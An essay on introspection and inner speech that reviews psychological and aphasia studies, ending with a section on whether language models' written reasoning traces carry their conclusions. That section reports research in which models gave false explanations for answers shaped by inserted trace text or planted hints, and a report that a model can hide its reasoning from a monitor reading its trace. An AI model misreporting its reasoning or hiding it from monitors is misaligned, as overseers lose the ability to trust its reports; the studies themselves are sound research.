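Nisbett and Wilson thought people were no better than outsiders at explaining their own judgements. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested this with much larger samples. Their volunteers made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes or pairs of real films. A table listed nine features of each option, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The volunteers then said how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers compared these answers with the weights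 that best explained each person's choices.

For homes, the average correlation between the weights a person reported giving to features and the actual weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For films it was 0.57. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only slightly. The researchers also described the task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average of only 0.44 for homes. Senior academics made the lowest predictions.

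The volunteers were less accurate about *how* they had combined the features, for example whether they had counted all the important ones equally. Just over a third of those choosing homes and just under half of those choosing films got this completely right, compared with about one in six expected by chance.

Morris and colleagues also used the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. They showed observers all of a volunteer's choices and paid them according to how accurately they worked out her weights. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, clearly below the volunteers' own in both cases. Observers of a similar age and background to the volunteer did no better than other observers, which makes it less likely that the volunteers were just relying on what people like them usually want.

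Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, studied influences that people are usually thought not to notice. They gave 727 people tasks that produce well-known biases, such as the halo effect, in which liking someone makes their other qualities seem better. People's reports of how much each bias had affected them correlated with its actual effect at between 0.3 and 0.45, so they were partly aware of these influences in general, though far from perfectly. In five experiments with 2,191 participants, Carlson (2023) found strong agreement between how much people said they wanted various outcomes and what they chose.

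The results refute the claim that people know no more than outsiders about why they choose things. They are less of a problem for Carruthers, who holds that people interpret themselves with better evidence than anyone else has. A volunteer who silently said "Too much traffic" each time she rejected a home could later recall this and infer that traffic had mattered to her. The observers saw only her choices, so both Carruthers and his opponents would expect her to identify what moved her more accurately than the observers did.

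The choices were also unusually easy to put into words. The features appeared in a table, and the researchers told the volunteers at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. On Ericsson and Simon's model, people can report a reason directly if they had it in mind as a reason at the time. This may be why the volunteers did so much better than the shoppers, who are unlikely to have said to themselves "It's on the right, so I'll take it". Morris and colleagues did not record anyone's inner speech, but they could test whether it helped by having some volunteers repeat a word aloud while choosing and checking whether their reports became less accurate.

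### From some self-interpretation to all

Carruthers argues from these and other cases that people often interpret themselves without noticing. Anyone who thinks people also have direct access to their thoughts must therefore explain when people use each method. Carruthers thinks nobody has done this in a way that fits all the evidence, and that the better explanation is that people always interpret themselves.

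Ericsson and Simon's model supplies part of the missing explanation. People can report a thought from memory if they had it in mind and are asked soon enough. Otherwise they have to work out an answer. This explains why the shoppers and the split-brain patients made mistakes when asked about causes they had never had in mind.

Carruthers's best evidence is about what people believe now, rather than what moved them. In one common type of experiment, students who strongly oppose a rise in tuition fees write an essay in favour of it. Some believe they have little choice, while others sign a statement that they are writing freely. Afterwards, only the second group report being less opposed to the rise, and some support it, although both groups argue equally well.

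Carruthers thinks the students who wrote freely feel bad about having done something harmful. When they see the question about fees, they try out possible answers in their heads and choose the one that makes them feel better. If a questionnaire first asks how important the issue is, they say it is not very important, and then report being as opposed to the rise as ever. He concludes that the students have not changed their minds. If those asked about fees first had direct access to their real opinion, they would know they were lying, which ought to make them feel worse.

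This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks people can always look up their beliefs. It is less clearly a problem for the recall account, because the students were answering a question about a long-standing opinion, not reporting a sentence that had just gone through their heads. On that account, recalling a silent sentence isn't supposed to reveal long-standing opinions.

The vehicle view also suggests a different interpretation. Suppose a student silently tries out "A small rise might be all right", feels relieved and accepts it. Carruthers says that nothing could plausibly make her form a new belief then. But on Frankish's account, accepting a sentence and adopting a policy of reasoning from it is one way to form a judgement. She may have made up her mind as she answered, for a bad reason, and then reported her new opinion correctly. If she refuses to sign a petition against the rise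 the following week, she probably did change her mind, but if she signs it without hesitation, Carruthers is probably right that she never did.

Carruthers can still argue that it is simpler to suppose people have one way of knowing their thoughts than two, but this argument carries little weight for inner speech. He already has to assume a short-term memory for inner speech, because without it people would have no silent sentences to interpret. That memory is enough to let someone repeat what she has just said to herself, so the recall account doesn't add a second faculty to explain this.

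His step from "sometimes" to "always" is more plausible for people's attitudes, such as whether they were judging, than for what they were thinking. The shop manager on the bus could recall the words "Colin took the money" and still not know whether she had been judging or rehearsing, and nothing in the think-aloud studies suggests that she could find out from short-term memory. But none of these experiments tests the step for attitudes. To do that, researchers would have to stop people just after a silent sentence, ask whether they had concluded that it was true or were only considering it, and compare the answers with what they went on to do.

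## Reasoning when inner speech is blocked, scarce or lost

Psychologists have run many experiments to test whether people can still draw conclusions while reciting something aloud, such as the days of the week, which is meant to block inner speech. They have also studied people who report very little inner speech and people who lost much of their language through brain damage.

The competing views make different predictions about these cases.

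| View | Reasoning without inner speech | Knowledge of one's own conclusions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All thinking is in natural language | Fails once language itself has gone | Fails too |
| All conscious propositional thoughts are imaged sentences (Carruthers in 1998) | Continues only unconsciously | Depends on self-interpretation |
| Some conscious judgements are imaged sentences | Changes where it relied on those sentences | Gets worse where people relied on recalling the words |
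| Imaged sentences express judgements, and people interpret them (Carruthers now) | Continues | Gets worse, because useful evidence is missing |
| Inner speech is only an aid | Gets worse where words help with memory or self-control | Gets worse where words help people keep track |

Carruthers's old and current views both predict that people will know their own conclusions less well without inner speech, so evidence that they do would not decide between those views. Evidence that people reason badly without inner speech would not support the vehicle view much either, because losing a useful tool could impair reasoning as much as losing the judgement itself. The experiments are a better test of the claim that all thinking is in natural language, because that claim implies that people who have lost language cannot reason.

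### Judging arguments while counting aloud

De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues (2026), in *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, give the example of someone who receives a security code by text message and repeats it silently until she has typed it in. Psychologists think she does this with much of the machinery she would use to say the code aloud. Articulatory suppression keeps that machinery busy, for instance by making her say "the, the, the", so that she cannot use it to rehearse the code silently.

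*Visual and Verbal Processing in Reasoning* (Brooks, 1984) reprints an experiment that Brooks and Jonathan Evans published in 1981. Thirty-six students judged whether the conclusions of 48 short arguments about coloured shapes followed logically. One type of argument was "If it is a triangle then it is red; it is not red; so it is not a triangle." Twelve students worked in silence, twelve counted repeatedly from one to six at about four words a second, and twelve repeated six random digits, which changed with each problem and so also had to be remembered.

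Evans and Brooks expected counting to make the students less logical, but found little sign of this. The silent students accepted 79% of the clearly valid arguments, the counting students 71% and those repeating random digits 78%. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The counting students were faster, taking about six seconds per problem, while the silent students took between eight and nine. Those repeating random digits took nearly twelve seconds, but Evans and Brooks suspected that they memorised the digits before starting on the problem.

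Bernués and Jorba are wrong to regard this experiment as conclusive evidence against Bermúdez's claim that people need sentences to think consciously about their thoughts. With only twelve students in each group, Evans and Brooks could easily have missed a real drop of eight percentage points. In later experiments with problems of this type, Brooks found that suppression tended to make people less logical, though the effect was marked in only one. Evans and Brooks's students were also reading the arguments in English, and Bermúdez allows that a written sentence can serve the same purpose as one in inner speech.

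The experiment counts against the idea that people have to talk themselves through each step of an argument. Evans and Brooks suggested that silent talk may slow reasoning down, as some psychologists think it slows reading, or that counting may have made the students concentrate harder. Someone who accepts Carruthers's 1998 argument could reply that the counting students reached their conclusions unconsciously. The experiment can't rule this out, because the students answered by pressing a key for "yes" or "no". Their answers show what they concluded, but not how they knew it or whether they knew it before their fingers moved.

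### What a busy mouth may leave intact

Suppression may not remove all inner speech. In 1981 Derek Besner and colleagues asked volunteers to decide whether printed non-words would sound like real words, as "brane" does, which requires working out the sound of the letters. According to Brooks, repeating something aloud about 170 times a minute did not make the volunteers slower or less accurate. At faster rates they made more mistakes but still took no longer. Besner and colleagues concluded that suppression does not stop people from turning print into sound, though it may stop them from preparing to say the word.

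If they were right, someone whose mouth is busy may still be able to hear words in her head. This matters because we can imagine hearing a sentence as well as saying it. The woman reciting the days of the week might have heard a faint "The shop will be shut by now" in her head between saying "Tuesday" and "Wednesday".

Condensed inner speech may be even harder to block. As De Livio and colleagues note, some researchers think inner speech stops before articulation. If they are right, a task that occupies the mouth may not affect it. This is less of a problem for the claim that judgements are *imaged* sentences, since very condensed speech contains no imaged sentence. It is more of a problem for Kompa, who counts any episode that reaches the selection of words as inner speaking. On that definition, a person could speak silently about the shop while saying "Tuesday" aloud, so suppression could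 hardly test the theory.

Experimenters also disagree about how to carry out suppression. De Livio and colleagues reviewed 147 studies from roughly the previous ten years and found no validated standard. Some experimenters had people repeat a meaningless syllable, and others a word such as "December", which might bring its own thoughts to mind. Some had people speak aloud, while others had them whisper or mouth the words, which is hard to check. People who repeat a word slowly may slip in some inner speech between repetitions, but the effort of repeating it very fast may disrupt every kind of thinking.

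### Working out what someone else believes

A well-matched control task can change the result. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* describes an experiment in which Newton and de Villiers asked adults to work out what someone with a false belief would do while repeating speech as they heard it. Repeating speech disrupted their performance, but a non-verbal task did not. This seemed to show that people need language to think about false beliefs. But when Dungan and Saxe matched the two secondary tasks more closely for difficulty, both disrupted performance to a similar degree.

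In Dungan and Saxe's films, an actor dressed as a rabbit put some carrots under a box, and another dressed as a cat moved them to a second box and then a third, sometimes while the rabbit was away. To choose the most likely ending, viewers had to keep track of where the rabbit thought the carrots were. Bernués and Jorba also describe an experiment by Forgeot d'Arc and Ramus, who showed silent cartoons to young adults who were repeating a stream of words. The viewers did somewhat worse overall, but no worse at working out false beliefs in particular.

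Bermúdez replies that experiments like these may involve only simpler relatives of thinking about thoughts. For example, a viewer might predict where the rabbit will look by remembering what it has seen, without considering what it thinks. This worry is reasonable for many animal experiments but less so here, because the rabbit's last sight of the carrots leaves it with a false belief about where they are. According to Bernués and Jorba, Bermúdez himself had earlier counted false-belief tests as cases of attributing thoughts.

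Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan (2023), in *Verbal interference paradigms*, reviewed 101 studies that included both verbal interference and a control task. They concluded that inner language probably helps people remember and categorise things that have obvious names. It also seems to help people keep track of intermediate results in mental arithmetic and prompt themselves, for instance to resist an impulse or remember which of two tasks comes next. They found less evidence that it helps people understand other minds or reason about fine visual detail.

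Most of the benefits in this list are ones a tool would provide. A person can remind herself to subtract by saying "minus", and the word need not be a judgement that she should subtract. Mental arithmetic is less clear. When someone working out 14 times 12 silently says "a hundred and forty", she has found an answer to part of the problem. The words could be her judgement about that part or a note that preserves a judgement she has already made, and suppression would interfere with either.

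An average result can also hide large differences between people. In Gauker's *Symposium on Inner Speech* (2026), the neuroscientist Bo Yao describes an experiment in which people watch blurred films of everyday objects slowly become clear, and press a key when they recognise the object. In one condition they keep saying "aluminium", and in another they tap a foot. In a pilot with 24 people, the effect of saying "aluminium" depended on how much they usually thought in words. This is only a pilot, and recognising an object is a simple judgement. But if the same holds for reasoning, an experiment that includes both people who often think in words and people who rarely do could find no average effect, even though some participants relied heavily on inner speech.

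### People who report little inner speech

Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan proposed the name *anendophasia* for not experiencing inner speech. In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (2024), they used a questionnaire to select 46 adults who reported little inner speech and 47 who reported a lot, and gave both groups four tasks.

The group with little inner speech did worse at judging whether the names of two pictured things rhymed and at remembering short lists of words in order. The groups did not differ reliably in the other two tasks. One required people to keep switching between two kinds of sum. The other tested whether two pictures are harder to tell apart when both show things from the same category, such as cats.

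Both tasks that showed a difference were about words. Bernués and Jorba note that even on these tasks, people with little inner speech did worse only if they did not talk aloud. It seems they could produce the words and had trouble mainly when they kept them silent.

The result for switching is more surprising, because blocking inner speech often makes switching harder. People who have never had much inner speech may have found other ways to remind themselves what to do next, such as picturing a sign or counting on their fingers. Someone who starts repeating a word in a laboratory to block inner speech has no time to develop a substitute. So finding no difference between the groups doesn't show that inner speech does nothing for people who have it.

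The study's biggest weakness is that it relies on a questionnaire. People who report very little inner speech could be mistaken about it, as Hurlburt's volunteers in Berlin were when they overestimated theirs. The group's scores were also low rather than zero, which limits what the study can show about people with no inner speech.

The answers predict who can judge rhymes, which suggests that they reflect a real difference and not only how people like to describe themselves. Gauker's symposium also includes a brain-scanning study of people at rest, presented by the linguist Jutta Mueller. In those who reported more inner speech, activity in the brain's language areas was more closely linked to activity in areas involved in abstract reasoning and in combining information from the senses. This is a correlation, and it does not show whether anyone in the study lacked inner speech altogether.

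Such people would be a serious problem for Carruthers's 1998 position, which implies that they have no conscious propositional thoughts unless they imagine language in some other form, such as written words. They could have pictures and feelings in mind but could never consciously conclude, for example, that a shop was shut. Hardly anyone would accept this about a colleague who says she has no inner voice and then explains in detail what she has just been thinking. A defender could reply that she is interpreting herself without noticing, which is possible, but would have to say the same about every conscious conclusion she has ever reported.

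Jorba also cites these people in objecting to the interpretive theory, since it is hard to believe that they don't know what they are thinking. Even if Carruthers is right that they can interpret other evidence, his theory implies that they should have less evidence and so know their own thoughts less well than other people know theirs. Nedergaard and Lupyan did not test this, since all four of their tasks measured performance, not how well people knew what they had concluded.

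Bernués and Jorba also argue that if inner speech were essential to reflective thinking, people without it would have difficulties that someone would have noticed long ago. This is a fair argument against a complete inability to reflect, but it does little to rule out smaller differences, which can go unnoticed for a very long time. Scientists did not describe colour blindness until the eighteenth century, although it affects what people see every day. The 2024 results are also compatible with the claim that *some* people's conscious judgements are imaged sentences. The woman with the watch may judge in words while her flatmate judges in some other way.

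### Small children who know when they are unsure

Young children may also think about their own thoughts without inner speech. Bernués and Jorba describe a study by Gardier and Geurten (2024) of children aged between two and a half and four and a half. The children saw some pictures and later had to choose the one they remembered. After each choice, they pointed to a drawing of a confident character if they were sure, or a doubtful one if they were not. They could also ask for a clue when they thought they had chosen wrongly.

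In a second study, Langenhoff and colleagues taught children aged four to six which toys belonged to a made-up category called "blickets". The children picked out some blickets and said how sure they were. Then another person, introduced as an expert, made her own choices. When she disagreed with the children, they became less sure and made more effort to find further information. The six-year-olds responded much as the younger children did.

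Bernués and Jorba argue that these children were consciously evaluating their beliefs before the age at which Vygotsky thought inner speech emerges, around six or seven. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough report that children generally begin to rehearse words silently at about seven, when they start to confuse similar-sounding words in memory tests as adults do.

The date is less certain than this suggests. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough also report that children as young as 18 months may be able to keep the sound of a word in mind. This need not contradict Vygotsky, because keeping a word's sound in mind is different from using words to guide one's own thinking. But the vehicle view requires only that a child sometimes has a sentence in mind that has the effects of a judgement. A four-year-old who never rehearses lists might still silently say "That one's a blicket". Alderson-Day and Fernyhough point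 out, when discussing children's talk to themselves, that a child who seems silent could be using inner speech all the time.

Children of this age also talk aloud while they work on problems. Bernués and Jorba accept that the children might have done so here, but reply that this would help Bermúdez only if the children put into words the belief they were assessing.

Bermúdez's suggestion about simpler relatives of thinking about thoughts is more convincing for the younger children than for the adults. A two-year-old who points to the doubtful character may be responding to a feeling of uncertainty, without representing her belief or its relation to any evidence. The older children's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because they lowered their confidence in response to what an expert thought. But disagreement might just make a child feel less sure.

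If these children are responding to a feeling, the result still matters for self-knowledge. Munroe holds that a feeling of rightness makes an imaged sentence function as a judgement. The study of the youngest children suggests that a similar feeling can attach to a choice of picture, perhaps before a child uses much inner speech. The feeling could then settle a question without a sentence, and a person could notice how sure she was without recalling any words. How sure someone feels is some guide to whether she was judging or only supposing, which recalling a sentence does not reveal.

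### Reasoning with severe aphasia

Damage to the left side of the brain, most often from a stroke, can cause *aphasia*, a loss of language that may affect speaking, understanding, reading and writing. The most severe cases affect all four. Unlike repeating a word in a laboratory, aphasia can deprive people of grammar, and it lasts long enough for researchers to test many kinds of reasoning.

In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man, known as S.A., whose grammar was severely impaired in both speech and writing. He could still work out the causes of events and recognise that someone else had a false belief. Five years later, Varley and colleagues tested arithmetic in three men with similar impairments. The men had great difficulty using word order to work out who had done what to whom in a sentence. Yet they treated a subtraction and its reverse as different, and they could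 solve problems with brackets, where the order of the steps depends on the structure of the expression.

These results are very hard to reconcile with the idea that all reasoning is in natural language. The thought that someone else believes the carrots are in the first box is structured. If it used the grammar of English, a man who had lost most of that grammar should have been unable to think it.

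These cases are also a problem for one of Carruthers's early proposals, that people think unconsciously in the *logical form* of natural-language sentences, which has grammar but no sound. He could say that the brain damage stopped the men from using their grammar to speak or understand language, but left it available for thinking. This is possible, but it makes the proposal hard to test, because any preserved reasoning would then count as a sign of preserved grammar. There is a similar difficulty with Kompa's claim that any thought with a grammar and word meanings is inner speaking. Kompa would have to say either that the men's speech systems still supplied the grammar or that their thoughts had another kind of structure.

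Munroe's claim about exact numbers is easier to defend. The three men had some trouble with number words, but they could use written digits, the kind of alternative code he allows for.

These men all learned to reason before they lost language, so their cases cannot show whether a person could acquire these abilities without it. They also kept some understanding of single words. If "shut" came to S.A.'s mind as he looked at a locked shop, he may have had a fragment of inner speech, but it would be hard to argue that his judgement was a full imaged sentence.

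### Language areas and thinking

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), by Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, combines cases like these with evidence from brain scans. Fedorenko and colleagues find each volunteer's language areas by comparing brain activity while she reads sentences with activity while she reads strings of non-words. They then check whether those areas are active during other tasks. The areas respond strongly to language in any form, but very little when people do sums, solve logical problems or think about other people's minds. In an earlier study, Martin Monti, Lawrence Parsons and Daniel Osherson found that judging arguments built from words like "if" and "or" relied mainly on areas outside the language regions.

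Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson add that some people have fluent language but serious intellectual difficulties, so language is not enough for reasoning either. They also point to features of languages that suit communication, such as the tendency for common words to be short, which saves speakers effort. They conclude that language mainly serves to pass thoughts between people, and has contributed to human intelligence largely by letting people hand down what they have learned.

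The evidence that reasoning can happen without language is strong. The conclusion about what language is for has less bearing on inner speech. Vygotsky too thought inner speech starts as communication, and people can think with something that developed for another purpose, as when they count on their fingers.

A defender of the vehicle view can also question whether the scans cover the right cases. The scans show that the language areas are quiet when someone solves a logic problem, but those areas are presumably active when she silently says "The shop will be shut by now", since something has to produce the sentence. Studies of verbal interference also suggest that people use language in some tasks they could probably manage without it. A person with aphasia who does a sum shows that it can be done without words, but it does not follow that everyone else does it that way.

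The results therefore refute the claim that people need language for all their reasoning. Together with reports of unsymbolized thinking, they also make it unlikely that every conscious conclusion is an imaged sentence, although a determined defender could insist that S.A. reached all his conclusions unconsciously. They do not refute the claim that some conscious judgements are imaged sentences, because the woman might have judged in English when she turned round, even though her brain could have got the answer in another way.

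The vehicle view therefore remains unrefuted, but partly because it predicts so little. If a defender can say after every result that the remaining judgements were unconscious or had another vehicle, no experiment on blocked or lost speech will count against it. The view would be easier to test if its defenders named judgements that people can make only in words. Dennett suggests that some inferences become possible only once thoughts are in sentences, which is a start, but nobody has yet produced a clear example in which the sentence must serve as the judgement itself and not just help people keep track of the steps.

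### Knowing whether one got it right

Most of this research measures how well people reason. In 2017 Langland-Hassan, with Gauker and three other colleagues, also measured how well people could tell whether they had answered correctly. *Metacognitive deficits in categorization tasks in a population with impaired inner speech* compares people who had aphasia after a stroke with healthy people of similar age and education.

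The researchers first used a silent rhyming task to check that the people with aphasia had trouble with inner speech as well as with speaking aloud. In this task, a person has to find the names of things and compare their sounds without saying them. Both groups then did three kinds of categorisation.

- In *visual* trials, the things that went together shared a feature that people could see, such as a colour.
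- In *thematic* trials, they belonged to the same kind of scene, as a bucket and spade belong on a beach.
- In *categorial* trials, they belonged to the same category but need not look alike or turn up in the same place, as a kettle and a hairdryer are both electrical appliances.

The categorial trials might depend more on words. For illustration, she can see that two things are red, but she can't see in the same way that a kettle and a hairdryer belong together. The label "electrical appliance" would give her something to check her choice against.

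People with aphasia categorised things as well as the healthy group in all three kinds of trial. They also judged their own accuracy about as reliably in the visual and thematic trials, but less reliably in the categorial trials.

This result is especially interesting because it separates making a judgement from knowing how good it is. The main alternative explanations do not easily fit it. If people with aphasia had misunderstood the question about their accuracy, they should have judged their accuracy badly in every kind of trial. If the categorial trials had been too hard, they should have chosen wrongly more often. The pattern also fits what the youngest children could do. A child may be able to feel unsure, without words, about a picture she remembers, but may find it easier to check an abstract category with a label.

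Langland-Hassan and colleagues called their evidence preliminary, with good reason. The groups were small, so the researchers could have missed real differences in the visual and thematic trials. A stroke that damages language regions can also damage nearby areas that help people monitor themselves. And people who fail a silent rhyming task may still have inner speech. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* reports a pilot study in which most participants with aphasia said they used inner speech often. One who used it less said he did not always hear words in his head but saw them, as if on a teleprompter. He might do badly at rhymes and still have a sentence in mind when he reached a conclusion.

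If the result holds up, several theories can explain it. Bermúdez can say that people need words to evaluate their thoughts. Carruthers can say that a person who cannot silently name the category has less evidence to interpret. On the vehicle view, the healthy people judged "They're both appliances" in words and could then go back over that judgement, while the people with aphasia reached the same answer in a form that was harder to examine. On the expression view, the healthy people could go back over the same words, but the words were a record of the judgement.

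The study also tests a different ability from the one Carruthers's early account of self-knowledge explains. On that account, a person reports her thought by repeating a remembered sentence. The participants could see which things they had put together, so they didn't need a sentence to know what they had decided. They had to judge whether the decision was right, and remembering a sentence doesn't settle that. A healthy shopper who remembers silently saying "The shop will be shut by now" still has to look at her watch again to find out whether she was right.

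## Whether a language model's written reasoning carries its conclusions

When a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, researchers can easily delete one sentence and see what the model concludes without it, which they cannot do with a person's silent speech. They can therefore investigate in a model the question that the vehicle view raises about people, which is whether the sentences carry out the reasoning or only report reasoning done elsewhere.

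### How a model writes a trace and reads it back

Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* how a language model produces text. Given a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, the model calculates how probable each possible next token is. The system picks one, adds it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back into the model.

Suppose someone asks a model whether a woman can still buy milk if it is ten to nine, the shop shuts at nine and the walk takes fifteen minutes. The model might write "The walk takes fifteen minutes, so she will arrive at five past nine. The shop will be shut by then" and then answer "No". When it answers, its input contains the question and the two sentences of the trace. The model does a lot of calculation inside its layers at each step, but that calculation depends only on the question and the text so far.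 So an experimenter who rewrites the trace controls everything the earlier steps pass on to the answer.

This doesn't show that the written sentences produce the answer. The question already contains all the facts, so the model's internal calculations might have favoured "No" before it wrote anything. The trace would then resemble an imaged sentence on the expression view. Or the model might work out the arrival time only as it writes, so that its answer depends on the words "five past nine". Someone reading the trace could not tell which had happened.

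Millière and Buckner reject the objection that a language model only predicts words and so has no conclusions for a trace to carry. They argue that what a system learned to do in training doesn't fully describe what it does afterwards. Developers also train models further, for example to follow instructions. Whether a trace contributes to the answer therefore has to be tested by experiment. Millière and Buckner add that finding a piece of information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Showing that the model behaves differently when the information is removed is better evidence. Trace editing applies the same logic to the written text.

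### How far a trace resembles inner speech

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner proposes that language models could serve as the inner speech of a larger artificial mind, alongside separate systems for perception, memory and imagination. He builds on Vygotsky's idea that talking to oneself helps organise other abilities. A child learning to tie her shoes, for instance, may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears to keep the steps in order. Buckner doubts that a language model could be such a mind on its own, because in its basic form it has no senses, no lasting memories of its conversations and no stable goals.

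His proposal fits the view that inner speech is an aid at least as well as it fits the vehicle view. The rhyme helps the child move her hands in the right order, but it need not be her judgement about what to do next. If a model's text coordinated other systems in the same way, those systems, rather than the text, might reach the conclusions.

Liang, Tay and Dennis (2026), in *Private speech*, see a partial parallel between traces and inner speech, since people and models both use words to break a problem into steps and test ideas. But they avoided reasoning models to study spontaneous self-talk, because developers train those models to write out their steps. Instead they told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, that it was a small child alone in a room with building blocks, and sorted 509 of its remarks into types, such as plans, exclamations and commands to itself. The mix closely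 matched that of children in one study (a correlation of 0.93) but not in another (0.01). Liang and colleagues think the results differed because the children in the first study were playing freely, while those in the second had a set task. The close match may show only that GPT-4o had learned how small children talk.

In a 2024 study, Stephen Mann and Daniel Gregory asked an older OpenAI model about rhymes, which psychologists use to test people's inner speech. Its answers included the claim that it had inner speech, and it passed some of the tests, but it was inconsistent about rhymes between made-up words. Mann and Gregory concluded that its behaviour was not enough to show that it had inner speech.

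A trace also gives a model something to describe when it reports how it reached an answer. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe how it had written it. Its account included reading the poem aloud several times and making small adjustments. Gemini cannot read aloud, and it had produced the poem in a single pass. Comșa and Shanahan note that the claim about adjustments might make sense for a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Such a model could have drafted and revised the poem in its trace, and anyone with the trace could check whether it had.

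Unlike an imaged sentence, which is an image of speech, a trace has no sound. So the binding problem, of how one state could represent both the sound of a sentence and its meaning, doesn't arise for a trace in the same form. But we also can't learn from a trace whether an auditory image could be a judgement, or whether any judgement is conscious. At most, experiments on traces can show that sentences of a natural language can play a judgement's causal role.

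A trace is also an exact record. A model can use every word of its trace for as long as the text remains in its input, whereas the woman with the watch can recall her silent sentence for only a few moments and may get a word wrong. A model's false report about its trace is therefore unlikely to be a simple failure of memory.

Training can shape a model's reasoning traces directly, and for anyone reading them this is the most important difference from human inner speech. Developers can reward or penalize the text of a trace, deliberately or by accident, whereas nobody can reward or punish a child for silent sentences that no one else hears. A trace may therefore look like careful reasoning because training rewarded text that looked careful, whether or not that reasoning produced the answer.

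### Changing the trace

In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested earlier versions of Anthropic's Claude models by cutting their written reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it or paraphrasing it. In the example about the milk, an experimenter could change the reasoning to say that the walk takes five minutes, so the woman will arrive at five to nine. If the model now answers "Yes", its answer depended on the written reasoning. If it still answers "No", it probably worked from the question and ignored the altered sentence. Paraphrasing tests whether the answer depends on the meaning of the words or on their exact wording. If the meaning is what matters, saying the same thing in other words should not change the answer.

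*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues found that the influence of a model's written reasoning on its conclusions varied a great deal from task to task. This fits what the experiments on people suggest. Someone may need words to do a long sum but not to see that a shop is dark.

Deleting a sentence can also mislead, because the model may reach the same answer by another route even if the sentence produced it the first time. The evidence from aphasia has the same weakness.

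Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted new text instead. They wrote 50 requests whose answers predictably include a particular item, such as Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They gave each request 100 times to DeepSeek-R1 and to a large and a small version of Qwen3, all of which show their traces. They then repeated this with a sentence at the start of the trace saying that the model should leave the item out. The sentence gave either a plausible reason, such as that propagandists had misused Einstein's name, or a hostile one, such as that Einstein was human and the model hated humans.

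Without the inserted sentence, all three models included the expected item more than 99% of the time. When a model left the item out, Hao and colleagues asked it why. The table shows how often the item stayed in the list and how often the model's explanation gave the inserted reason as its own.

| Model | Item kept, plausible reason | Item kept, hostile reason | Reason given, plausible | Reason given, hostile |
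| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The first two columns are strong evidence that sentences in a trace can change an answer. They don't show that the sentences a model writes itself usually have this effect, because the inserted text was a blunt instruction that the model would rarely have written.

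The position of the words also mattered. The model treated a similar instruction as something the user wanted when Hao and colleagues put it in the user's request, and as its own decision when they put it in the trace. A model's input marks where the user's words end and the trace begins, whereas the shop manager on the bus had no such marker for her silent sentence.

The results do not show that the sentence passes Carruthers's test for a vehicle, which requires it to have a judgement's effects without first causing another event with the same content. A model can use the words "five past nine" only after its layers have turned them into numbers, and some of those numbers may represent the arrival time. A defender of the vehicle view could say that understanding the sentence consists in this conversion. An opponent could say that the numbers are a copy of the sentence in Mentalese, and that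 the copy has the judgement's effects. Editing the text cannot settle this, because any change to the words also changes the numbers.

There is some evidence that models need their written reasoning for difficult problems. Google published a safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the report that the model can often hide its reasoning from a monitor that reads the trace, but then does worse on hard tasks. If the trace only reported reasoning that had already happened, hiding that reasoning should not make the model worse at them. But the effort of hiding it might distract the model, as repeating a word can distract people.

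The explanations in the last two columns of the table bear on the recall account of self-knowledge, which says that people report a thought by repeating a sentence they remember. Unlike the shoppers in the stockings experiment, the models had a sentence to repeat. At least one answer referred to an instruction in the model's private "think" section, so that text was evidently still available. Yet the models usually gave some other reason, such as wanting to include a variety of fields. An exact record of a sentence therefore does not guarantee a correct report.

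Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment. They found that when Qwen3-8B gave these explanations, its internal activity partly resembled patterns associated with flattery and, less strongly, with dishonesty. This is weak evidence for concealment, since the figures they highlight are the strongest matches among many requests. A simpler explanation is that developers train models to avoid hostile remarks, so models rarely repeat one even when it is in the trace. This fits the higher rates for the plausible reasons, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B usually left out the plausible reasons too. The rates may also be somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues count a follow-up for every edited run, and some of those questions may have been about an item that was still on the list.

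### Planting a hint

Another kind of experiment adds something to the question that should not affect the answer, rather than editing the trace. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, or told them which answer someone favoured. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their written reasoning did not mention the influence. This is similar to the stockings experiment, with the advantage that researchers can give the same model the same question with and without the hint.

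In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In 2026 Young repeated the experiment with 498 multiple-choice questions and twelve models released for anyone to run.

1. A model answers a biology question without a hint and chooses, say, B.
2. Young asks again, adding that a Stanford professor who is an expert in biology believes the answer is D, which is wrong.
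3. If the model now chooses D, Young counts the hint as having influenced it. If it chooses anything else, he does not.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the new trace and decides whether it acknowledges relying on the professor's opinion.

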